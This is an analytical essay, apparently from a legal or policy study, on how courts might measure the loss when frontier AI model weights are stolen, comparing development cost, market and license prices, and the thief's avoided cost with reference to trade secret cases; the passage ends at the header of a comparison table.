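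The choice between rental prices and amortized cost is closer. Cottier and colleagues expected rental prices to overstate the cost, because frontier developers mostly own their chips or have private deals. "The cost of developing" most naturally means what the owner spent, so a court should probably use rental bills where the developer rented its chips and amortized cost where it owned them. A developer could argue that the cost should include the revenue it gave up by using its chips for training instead of renting them out or serving customers with them. Economists would count that revenue as a cost, but it isn't one in the ordinary sense of the word.

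Amortized cost also depends on how long the chips last. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the building cost evenly over five years, a 90-day training run that uses the whole site costs about $2.1 billion. Over three years, the same run costs about $3.3 billion. An accountant would give the buildings a longer life than the chips, which lowers both figures. The difference doesn't matter at sentencing, because both figures fall in the highest bracket of the loss table.

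Computing bills can also mislead, because the cost of training a model depends on when it was trained. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The same model would have cost less to train in a quarter when the company had spare capacity. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If the chips would otherwise have sat idle overnight, a defense expert could argue that the training cost little more than the electricity. A court would do better to use the average price of all the hours the company used, because the company bought the capacity with training in mind.

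### DeepSeek's published figures

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed costs for its V3 model. According to its December 2024 technical report, training took 2.788 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The main training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

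DeepSeek's figure for V3 leaves out part of the cost of building a frontier model, although many news stories in January 2025 treated it as the whole cost. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report expressly excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data, and the total contains nothing for salaries. The rental price of $2 per chip-hour is also an assumption. At that price, stealing V3 would add 18 offense levels, but at $1.50 it would add only 16, because the total drops below $5 million. At a guessed price of $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, buying the cluster's 2,048 chips would cost around $80 million.

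In September 2025 DeepSeek published a still smaller figure in *Nature* for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour. This covers an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero, the preparation of training examples and R1 itself, but not V3. Since the weights of both V3 and R1 are public, the figures are useful mainly to show how much an accurate cost figure can leave out.

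### What a final-run figure leaves out

Experiments are by far the largest expense left out of the cost of a final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. According to Denain and Wu, the rest went on small-scale tests of ideas, synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The $5 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI had spread some research costs over time.

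OpenAI's figures were leaked, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of research computing at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Even so, the share is under a quarter at all three companies, which matters for the legal questions below.

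Staff costs are harder to assign because researchers work on several models at once. In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting the experiments for each. Research staff, including their company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 65 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. If a developer paid its engineers partly in stock and the stock then rose twentyfold, a court could count the stock at its value on the day of the grant or at trial. The value on the day of the grant is much easier to justify, since the company did not spend the later increase on the model.

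Costs in newer company accounts appear to be of a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI reports, based on the companies' listing documents, that Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, and that MiniMax spent $142 million and $48 million respectively in the first nine months of that year. The staff figures cover wages for the whole company, including people who did not work on models.

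Post-training once added very little to the cost of a model, as DeepSeek's 5,000 hours for V3 suggest. It now often includes long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in this phase because the model spends much of it generating text. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 5 to 20 percent in their main description and even less in their appendix. An estimate that applies the ordinary utilization rate to the whole run will therefore be too low.

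Training data can be nearly free or very expensive. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Prosecutors might want to count some of that as the cost of data for Claude. But Judge Alsup had ruled in the case that training on the books was fair use, while acquiring and keeping the pirated copies was not. A defendant would argue that the settlement was a cost of breaking the law rather than of developing the model, and would probably win.

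### What the 2026 accounts show

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to its October 2026 securities filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, for which Epoch AI puts this expense at nearly $10 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

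These figures are totals for whole companies, not the cost of a model, and much of the money pays for answering customers' requests. Epoch AI used press reports to divide Anthropic's 2025 expenses into $4.1 billion for training, $2.7 billion for serving customers and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of the training money, as at the other three companies, the final runs for all the models Anthropic released that year would have cost roughly $400 million to $900 million. That range is extrapolated from the other companies, and a court should want better evidence.

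Outsiders can't calculate a reliable hourly price from the accounts either. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing omits how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. They also describe a change in how the company records its costs. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and will spread those costs over time. Two identical training runs a year apart could therefore be recorded at quite different costs.

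The writer Dror Poleg charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database over time. By July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, using the amortized method and adjusting for inflation. That suggests around $400 million, though the database has cost estimates for only some models. A prosecutor would need the developer's internal records rather than these estimates, and would have to match the log of each training job to the bills for the machines it ran on. Federal law lets the judge keep such records confidential in a trade secret case, so a developer would not have to publish them to prove its costs.

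### What "that information" means

How a court reads "that information" in the guideline matters more than whether it uses rental prices or amortization, because final runs are a small part of research spending. If the phrase means the numbers in the stolen file, their development cost might be the final run plus the data and staff time behind it. If it means the knowledge that went into the file, the cost includes years of experiments. For OpenAI in 2024, the computing alone would be $500 million on the first reading and $5 billion on the second, spread over several models in both cases.

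There are good arguments for the narrow reading. Someone who copies only the weights learns little about the experiments behind them, so the research remains secret and the developer can still use it for its next model. It seems wrong to hold a thief responsible for the cost of information the thief never had.

Prosecutors can answer with the text of the note. For property in general, it lets a court use the victim's replacement cost when market value is not a suitable measure. A developer that lost its only copy of the weights but kept all its know-how could replace them for about the price of another final run. If "the cost of developing" meant replacement cost, the note would have little reason to list it separately for trade secrets. In ordinary usage, too, the cost of developing a drug does not mean the cost of making the last batch. In *You*, the figure of nearly $120 million was for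 developing the coating formulas, not for writing them down.

The better reading is probably somewhere between these. A court could count experiments that decided how the stolen model was built, such as smaller trial runs to choose its architecture or data mix, and leave out general research that would have happened anyway. Making that distinction requires detailed records. Developers don't necessarily label each experiment with the model it served, and an employee who labels them for the prosecution after the theft has an incentive to count too many. Most of this difficulty disappears if the thief also took the training code and experiment logs, because the methods are then part of what was stolen.

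### Several models on one base

Developers commonly train one large base model and turn it into several products. Suppose the base cost $300 million, the developer spent $20 million on each of three products made from it, and a thief took one. Counting only the spending on that product gives $20 million, which adds 20 levels. Including a third of the base cost gives $120 million, which adds 24, and including all of it gives $320 million, which adds 26. R1 and its base model, V3, are a real example. R1's own cost of $294,000 would add 10 levels, while the combined cost of $5.87 million would add 18.

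Accountants have long argued about how to divide joint costs, and no method is uniquely correct. A refinery can divide the cost of crude oil among gasoline, diesel and tar by weight or by selling price, and the two methods give different answers. When Denain and Wu added up final training runs, they counted each base model once, even if the developer had also released a tuned version. That is the right rule for a company's total spending, because counting the base model again for the tuned version would overstate the total.

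Valuing a theft is different because each of the three products contains essentially everything the developer paid $300 million for, regardless of what else it built from the same base. So there is a strong case for counting the full cost of the base once, however many of the products the thief took. In the example, taking all three would mean $360 million, rather than the $960 million that results from counting the base three times. The defense could still reasonably argue for counting only a third of the base cost for each stolen product if the developer had divided the cost that way in its own books before anyone was charged.

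Sometimes two lines of models each contribute to the other's development. DeepSeek used material from an internal R1-line model to improve V3 in post-training, then built the published R1 on V3. The 5,000 hours for V3's post-training do not include the cost of developing the internal model. In such a case, a court can only choose a sensible boundary and check that it hasn't counted the same hours twice.

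### Failed runs, checkpoints and small models

Nobody has settled whether the cost of abandoned training runs should count toward the value of stolen model weights when a court sentences someone for trade secret theft. The oil industry faces much the same issue with dry holes and has two accepted ways of treating them. A company can add the cost of unsuccessful wells to the value of its reserves, or it can write that cost off and count only the cost of successful wells.

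Whether the cost of a failed training run should count depends partly on why the run failed. Chips break, and training sometimes becomes unstable, so engineers go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat a few days' work. A court should count this as an ordinary cost of making the model, like scrap in a factory. DeepSeek reported that V3 needed no such rollbacks, which is part of why its cost figure is so low. It is harder to decide whether to count a full-sized run that the developer abandoned but learned from. Civil courts accept that knowing what doesn't work can be a trade secret, but a thief who copied only the successful weights didn't take that knowledge. A court should include the cost of such a run only if it adopts the wider reading of "that information" and has evidence that the failure shaped the stolen model. It should exclude unrelated projects, such as an abandoned music generator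 when the stolen model writes code.

A thief might also take a checkpoint, one of the copies that developers save during training. Its cost is easy to calculate from the training logs. If the developer had used half the run's chip-hours when it saved the copy, half the cost of the run had gone into it. But a checkpoint's usefulness doesn't grow in proportion to its cost. One saved just before post-training may account for 90 percent of the spending and still make a poor assistant, although a skilled team could finish training it. The defense would point to its poor performance, but that is an argument about value, and a court that has chosen cost as its measure should apply it consistently.

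An incomplete copy is harder to value. Developers split large models across many files, and someone caught after downloading 60 percent of them generally can't run the model. It would be odd to value that unusable download at 60 percent of the development cost. Prosecutors would do better to prove that the thief intended to take the rest.

Smaller models cost much less to train. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o mini took roughly a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4o. But developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so the cost of training the small model can exclude most of the work that made it good. Meta trained the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 with help from Behemoth, a much larger model it had not released. If a developer builds the large model (the teacher) solely to train the small one (the student), the teacher's cost is part of the student's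 cost. If the teacher is also a product, its cost is another joint cost, and the case for charging all of it to the student is weaker than with a shared base, because a thief who takes the student doesn't get the teacher or anything equivalent to it.

### Cost as a measure of harm

Development cost is an attractive measure because both sides can check it. The bills predate the crime, auditors have reviewed many of them, and a defense expert can go through the job logs line by line. A judge who needs only a reasonable estimate could find the right row of the loss table without predicting next year's AI market.

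Cost is a poor guide to how much a model is worth. Epoch AI has reported that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out later and was the better model for most purposes, but a court that valued models by the cost of the final training run would treat stealing GPT-4.5 as the more serious crime. Cost can also be far below a model's value. A model that cost $50 million to train may bring in billions, and its owner would not sell it for anything close to $50 million.

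Measuring loss by development cost also produces a larger loss when the developer was wasteful. If two labs train equally capable models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each, one at 35 percent utilization and the other at 15 percent, the first spends $32 million and the second $75 million. A person who steals from the second lab therefore gets 2 more offense levels for an equivalent file. If the cost of experiments is included, a lab that tried a hundred bad ideas shows a larger loss than one that guessed right the first time. A court could correct for this by asking what an efficient developer would have spent, but it would then be estimating the cost of a hypothetical project and would lose the audited records that made cost an attractive measure.

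For the most expensive models, these flaws may have little effect on the sentence, because the ten-year maximum for a single theft count would already cap it. Lawyers would have more reason to dispute the method if the stolen model cost a few million dollars, or if the thief took one small model from a large family.

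## What access to a comparable model sells for

Fair market value, the first factor listed in the sentencing guideline, depends on what someone else would pay rather than what the owner spent on development. The usual definition, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Cartwright* (1973), is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither has to make the deal and both know the relevant facts. The buyer and seller can be hypothetical, but a court needs real sales to judge what price they would agree on.

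Frontier weights rarely change hands. A developer that sold a copy would give a competitor its product and have no practical way to stop the buyer from leaking the file. Developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers or those of a few partners, and charge people to use them. A thin market may still be enough for a court to estimate what weights are worth. In *United States v. Greenwald* (1973), a stolen property case, the Sixth Circuit accepted a limited market in which chemical companies traded formulas with one another as evidence of the stolen formulas' value.

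The court also has to decide what the imaginary buyer gets. Buying a model outright, with the sole right to use it, would cost far more than buying one copy while the developer keeps selling access to others. A thief who copies a file leaves the developer in business, so a non-exclusive license is the closer match. The guideline for copyright crimes, §2B5.3, offers some support for this. For pirated software, it generally multiplies the retail price of one copy by the number of copies, rather than using the price of the whole copyright. Prosecutors could reply that §2B1.1 refers to the value of the property "copied", which might mean the original.

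### Prices per token

Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge separately for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. The prices below were current in November 2026. Those for Opus 5.5 come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The rest come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and rate card.

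| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | general |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | general |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | general |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $100 | approved customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | general |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | general |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 | approved customers |

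Few large customers pay exactly these rates. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs from $20 to $120 per million tokens, depending mostly on how long the customer will wait. Input that the model has recently processed costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8, which greatly reduces the bill for software agents that reread the same files hundreds of times. An expert who multiplied a customer's total tokens by the headline price could easily overstate the bill by a factor of two.

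Some other prices are too low to be good evidence of what the weights can earn. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, argued that the cheapest token prices are below the cost of serving the model, and that Meta sells its Muse Spark model near or below cost to weaken rivals that depend on model revenue. A price that a seller subsidizes for strategic reasons still shows what customers will pay.

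### Enterprise contracts

Large customers negotiate discounts, so their contracts are better evidence than the public price list. The standard version of Anthropic's enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per user, plus usage at the per-token rates. Nolan reported that Anthropic attributed a decrease of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to lower prices on new model versions and discounts in contracts. That is about 3.5 percent of the third quarter's $17 billion, though the company didn't say how much of the decrease came from discounts.

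The contracts also guarantee a developer little future revenue. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue yet to record at the end of September, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anyone valuing a model by its future sales therefore has to forecast whether a few large customers will stay when the next model comes out.

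Even a complete record of these contracts would give only the price of a service, which covers chips, electricity, support and the software around the model as well as the weights. To better estimate the price of the weights alone, a court would look at deals in which one company lets another hold a copy of the weights.

### Apple and Gemini

The best-known deal of this kind is Apple's agreement to use Google's Gemini models in Siri. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters (weights). In January 2026 the companies confirmed a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published by Google (2026), but they didn't give a price. CNET's *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, citing another Bloomberg report, said Apple had also considered Anthropic, whose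 model would have cost $1.5 billion a year.

Apple seems to get much more than a normal customer does. The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model* reports that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centers and can use it to produce smaller models.

A prosecutor could argue from this that a copy of a frontier model is worth at least $1 billion a year, which would add the maximum 30 offense levels. But Apple is paying for a series of models over several years, while a thief gets one file that soon goes out of date. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract rather than a license, so part of the money may pay for servers. Apple also has an enormous number of users, and a buyer with a hundredth of them would pay far less.

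However, $1 billion may understate what Google would have charged a buyer who could offer only money. The deal also gives Google access to about 1.5 billion iPhone users and perhaps a share of what they spend through Siri (Fortune, 2026), and Google may have given Apple a lower price in return.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 and expressly covers the model architecture, the weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning the models (Microsoft, 2025). In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that made the license non-exclusive, which brings it closer to what a thief with a copy has.

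Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models have no separate price. Microsoft obtained them as part of a partnership that began in 2019. The partnership also gave Microsoft a stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion in October 2025, and made OpenAI a very large customer of Microsoft's cloud business. Since April, Microsoft has not paid OpenAI any share of Microsoft's revenue.

OpenAI will pay Microsoft 20 percent of its own revenue through 2030, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The total is capped at $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). The 20 percent is a poor guide to a royalty rate because OpenAI owns the models and is paying the company that licenses them from it. The payments are better understood as part of Microsoft's return on its investment.

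### Licenses that came with staff

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a startup that had trained its own large models. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million: $620 million for a non-exclusive license to the models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. That August, Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and some of its researchers, and took a non-exclusive license to its models. The reported price was about $2.7 billion.

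The prices in these deals may not reflect what the models were worth, even though each deal included a payment for a non-exclusive license to a company's language models, as a court would want in a comparable. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's GPT-4, generally a stronger model than Inflection's, and it is hard to see why it would pay $620 million for a weaker one. Inflection reportedly used the money to give its investors a modest profit, which suggests that the parties worked out what the investors would accept and called it a license fee. Britain's competition regulator later treated the deal as a merger but cleared it. In Google's case, press coverage focused on Character.AI founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models after the deal.

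Most of the money in both deals probably paid for hiring staff. The license might have been worth a tenth of the total or half of it, and its share can't be determined from the announcements. The buyers' internal valuations would help, but a court would have to get them from companies that aren't parties to the case.

### From access to possession

A person who holds the weights can do things that customers of a hosted model cannot. Most of these abilities have no market price, but a few developers sell something close enough to give some indication of their value.

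Access to a model with fewer safeguards sometimes sells for more. Claude Fable 5.2 automatically sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, but approved customers can use Mythos instead. Sacra says Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic charged the same $10 and $50 for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. So the premium for fewer restrictions is between zero and 100 percent for customers the developer trusts. Someone who could never pass the vetting might pay much more, but no lawful seller would deal with them.

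Customers can buy retraining only for older models. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for customized versions of GPT-4.1, 50% more than the standard model's launch price, plus a fee for the training. It has since closed this service to new users. Developers' terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so the token price doesn't include that right either. Possessing the weights also makes such training more effective. With full access, a smaller model can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers, according to The Information, as quoted by MacTech (2026).

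Holding a copy of the weights also protects the holder's privacy and continued access to the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default, and it charges 10 percent extra to process requests only in the United States. Its customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for a time in 2026, but a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's servers.

But the holder has to pay for hardware and gets no updates or technical support. A server with eight H100s costs about $11,700 a month at $2 per chip-hour, and a very large model may need several servers. For $11,700, a company could instead buy about 290 million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that needs fewer tokens than that each month would spend more running its own copy, even if it got the weights for free. Possession is therefore worth most to buyers who would use the model heavily, modify it or sell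 access to others.

Nobody has a reliable multiplier for converting the price of access to a model into the price of possessing its weights. An expert who proposed one, such as three times the hosted price, would have little evidence for it besides these scattered premiums.

### Turning sales into a license value

A more defensible method ignores the multiplier and asks how much profit a buyer could make with the weights. The most the buyer would pay for a license is:

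(monthly sales at market prices − monthly cost of serving them) × months of remaining commercial life

For long periods, the court would also discount later months, because money next year is worth less than money now.

A company might sell access to a stolen model about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra and expect its customers to send 2 trillion tokens a month and receive 200 billion. At Astra's list prices, sales would be $24 million a month. If three-quarters of the input qualified for the lower rate on repeated text, sales would fall to $12.6 million, not counting the charge for storing that text.

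The company in the example would also have to pay to serve the model to customers. Anthropic reportedly had a gross margin of 40 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so serving took about 60 cents of each dollar of sales. That share has probably fallen since. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure, including training, so serving took less than 58 cents of each dollar. A new entrant would be less efficient than Anthropic, so 60 cents is a reasonable guess. After serving costs, the company would have about $5 million a month left, or $50 million if the model stays competitive for ten months.

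A buyer who paid the full $50 million would have no reason to make the deal, so the two sides have to split that amount. Patent courts once let experts assume that the owner would get 25 percent of the profit, but the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, rejected that rule in *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011) because it had no connection to the facts of any particular case. An even split has the same weakness, but if a court accepted one, the license would be worth $25 million.

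| Calculation | Result | Levels added |
|---|---|---|
| List price × tokens, no serving costs | $240 million | 26 |
| Likely sales less serving costs | $50 million | 22 |
| Half of that profit | $25 million | 20 |

All three rows describe the same buyer with the same file. The first row is the hardest to justify, although it is the easiest to explain to a judge.

The forecast of use is the weakest part. It should be based on the use a realistic buyer would make of one copy. The developer's own sales are a tempting substitute because the developer has records of them, but using them would credit the buyer with Anthropic's brand, sales staff and products such as Claude Code. It could also count other companies' money, because Anthropic's reported revenue includes the share that Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep when they resell Claude, according to Futurum Group's analyst note *Anthropic Files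 For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

### When a free model is nearly as good

Nobody would pay much for a model if a free one did the job almost as well. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. US providers such as Fireworks sell access to it, and anyone with the hardware can run their own copy.

The company in the example could make $5 million a month with the stolen model. If it could make $4 million with Kimi K3, the stolen model adds only $1 million a month, and the license is worth at most $10 million over ten months. Kimi K3's availability also limits what possessing the stolen weights is worth. Someone who runs Kimi K3 can already copy it, retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep their data private, so an expert shouldn't add a premium for those freedoms when valuing a closed model against it. The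 buyer pays only for the difference in ability, adjusted for any difference in running costs.

Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should push the price of access toward the cost of serving the model. The gap between that price and the price of a closed model of similar size roughly measures what secrecy earns the developer. This measure is unreliable if hosts are selling below cost, which PitchBook believes is happening at the bottom of the market.

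The defense's argument has limits. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the quarter when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so many customers thought the difference was worth paying for. A model that scores slightly lower on a test can fail halfway through a day-long task that the better model finishes. A court would need evidence about the tasks buyers care about and the best open-weight model available at the time.

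### Models that nobody can buy

Developers keep some models for their own research or release them only months after training. An unreleased model has no price, though it can still be a trade secret.

For a model that was unreleased when it was stolen, a court could start with the price of the nearest model on sale and adjust it for ability, but prices don't follow ability closely enough to do this by formula. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, while Fable 5.1 scored 32.4 percent, yet Anthropic charges 20 percent less for Fable 5.2. A formula based on those two models would give better models lower prices. If the developer released the stolen model between the theft and the sentencing, its launch price is much better evidence, provided the court allows for any training done after the theft.

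Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI shows that companies bargain over unreleased models. The 2025 version put models meant only for internal use or research in a separate category. Microsoft's rights to them last until 2030 at the latest, two years less than its rights to other models, but again there is no separate price. For a model that never went on sale, a judge could reasonably use replacement cost instead of market value, and the parties would be back to arguing about chip-hours.

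### Company valuations

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The valuation rose because investors raised their estimate of the company's future profits. Most of those profits will have to come from models it hasn't trained yet, so neither figure should be treated as the price of its existing weights.

A company's valuation also covers staff, customers, cash and contracts for computing capacity. Trying to isolate the value of the technology by subtraction would require a separate estimate for each of these, and an error of 5 percent in a $965 billion total is about $48 billion. A valuation is most useful as a check on an expert's figure. If the figure for one copy of one model comes to a third of the value of the whole company, it is probably wrong.

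### Asking prices and bribes

Sometimes the only price in the record is a criminal's asking price, which is weak evidence of market value if nobody accepted it. The evidence is just as weak if an undercover FBI agent agreed to the price, because the agent was never going to use the model and had no reason to bargain like a real buyer.

A completed sale is better evidence. In *United States v. Bottone* (1966), the Second Circuit concluded that stolen papers on how to make antibiotics were worth more than the $5,000 the statute required, because European drug companies would pay large sums for them. But it is easier to show that a value exceeds a threshold than to support an exact figure. A buyer of stolen weights risks prison, can't sue if the file turns out to be incomplete, and knows the thief may sell the same file again. These risks lower the price, and a court should adjust for them because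 fair market value assumes a lawful sale. Other buyers may pay more than any lawful customer would, because export controls keep them out of the legal market or because they want the model for something its developer would refuse to allow.

The size of a bribe mostly reflects what it takes to persuade an employee. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, offered an engineer at a subsidiary of its US supplier AMSC a contract worth about $1.7 million, and he gave it the software that controlled AMSC's turbines. The judge who sentenced Sinovel in 2018 put AMSC's loss above $550 million. A company that pays a bribe presumably expects the secret to be worth more than the bribe, so the bribe is a minimum estimate of the secret's value to that buyer. Sinovel's offer was less than 1/300 of the loss the judge found.

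## What the thief saves by stealing

A company that steals a secret gets something it would otherwise have had to develop or buy. Lawyers call the money it saves avoided cost, and several of the largest recent civil claims for trade secret theft rest on it. For stolen files, the calculation is:

avoided cost = cost of the thief's cheapest lawful route to an equivalent − cost of putting the stolen files to use

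The Restatement of Restitution, a summary of the law that judges often follow, values the use of someone else's intellectual property at what a competitor would have spent "to acquire or create equivalent materials by legitimate means". Judge Jordan (2022) quoted that passage with approval in *PPG Industries Inc v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass Co. Ltd*. The passage covers buying as well as building, and a company with several lawful options would normally take the cheapest.

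The second half of the formula should exclude costs that the lawful route also involves. A company that trained its own model would also need servers to run it, so the cost of servers cancels out. The cost of working out the stolen network's structure and writing software to run it doesn't cancel, but for weights it is usually small.

### The civil cases

In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services had taken thousands of files from Epic, which makes health-records software, and used them to compare Epic's product with its own. The Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million for the research Tata had avoided. The figure was supposed to reflect what that research would have cost Tata, not what it cost Epic. *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tata's own expert testified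 the estimate should be 30 to 40 percent lower because labor is cheaper in India. Punitive damages brought the total to $280 million, although Epic had suffered no economic harm, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Declines Solving Circuit Split on Awarding Avoided Costs* (2023).

The sums in *PPG* were much smaller. Tie Mao, a Chinese glass manufacturer, gave a former PPG employee a job and a signing bonus in exchange for a report on a new plastic for airplane windows. It then sent PPG's drawings, with the logo removed, to PPG's own mold supplier and asked for "the same molds". The supplier warned PPG, which sued. Tie Mao ignored the lawsuit for more than a year and lost by default, so the trial judge had to decide only the remedy.

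PPG couldn't prove that it had lost any sales, and there was no evidence that Tie Mao had sold any windows. The judge used PPG's research spending to estimate what Tie Mao had saved, cut about $1 million that the evidence didn't support, and tripled the remaining $8.8 million as punishment. The Third Circuit affirmed, relying on the fact that Tie Mao had used the secrets by ordering molds and planning a factory. The trial judge had gone further and suggested that a company that stole a famous soda recipe would owe the full research cost even if it never made any soda. The Third Circuit didn't adopt that view and upheld the award as payment for past use.

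*Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023) reached the opposite result. TriZetto makes software that health insurers use to process claims. Syntel was its subcontractor but ended the contract after one of Syntel's competitors bought TriZetto. Syntel kept using TriZetto's secrets to compete for consulting work. TriZetto's expert estimated that Syntel had avoided $285 million in development costs and that TriZetto had lost $8.5 million in profits. Syntel had made only $823,899 on the job in question. The jury awarded TriZetto the $285 million in avoided costs.

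The Second Circuit threw that award out. TriZetto still had its secrets, they were as valuable as before, and an injunction (a court order) barred Syntel from using them again. The court called the award "punitive damages under the guise of compensatory damages", as quoted by Yoo (2026), in *Syntel v. TriZetto*. It did leave room for avoided costs in other cases, depending on whether the thief had used the secret to develop a competing product, whether the theft had destroyed the secret's value, and whether a court could stop the thief from profiting further. A second trial on damages ended in a $70 million judgment for lost profits, according to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*

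The court also noted that TriZetto routinely let other companies use these secrets, often for free. It didn't calculate what a license would have cost Syntel, but if Syntel could have gotten one for little or nothing, its cheapest lawful option would have cost far less than $285 million.

In *Motorola v. Hytera*, former Motorola employees took its secrets to Hytera, a Chinese company that used them to build competing two-way radios. The Seventh Circuit (2024) explained that an owner can claim whichever is larger: the thief's profits, or the owner's losses plus any benefit to the thief not already covered by those losses. Hytera's profits were $135.8 million. Motorola's lost profits of $86.2 million plus the $73.6 million in research costs that Hytera avoided came to $159.8 million. The court affirmed only $135.8 million because Motorola hadn't appealed for the larger amount.

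Motorola originally asked for both Hytera's profits and the research costs Hytera avoided, a total of $209.4 million. That counts the same benefit twice, since money a company doesn't spend on research adds to its profits.

The most recent appeals decision is also against Tata. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) licensed insurance software to the insurer Transamerica, and Tata had access to it as a maintenance contractor. Tata used CSC's code and manuals to develop a rival platform, BaNCS. CSC found out when Tata employees accidentally copied a CSC employee on an email chain containing excerpts of the code. CSC's expert estimated that Tata had avoided $56.2 million in research costs and had expected $55.5 million in profit from the theft. The trial judge awarded the $56.2 million and added $112 million in punitive damages.

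Judge Higginson (2025), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Computer Sciences Corporation versus Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, upheld both sums. He found nothing in the Defend Trade Secrets Act that requires an owner to suffer a measurable injury before recovering for unjust enrichment. A company that avoids $1 million in costs by stealing a secret and goes on using it would otherwise keep the $1 million.

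### How far the courts disagree

| Case | Avoided cost | Result | Must the owner show harm beyond lost profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
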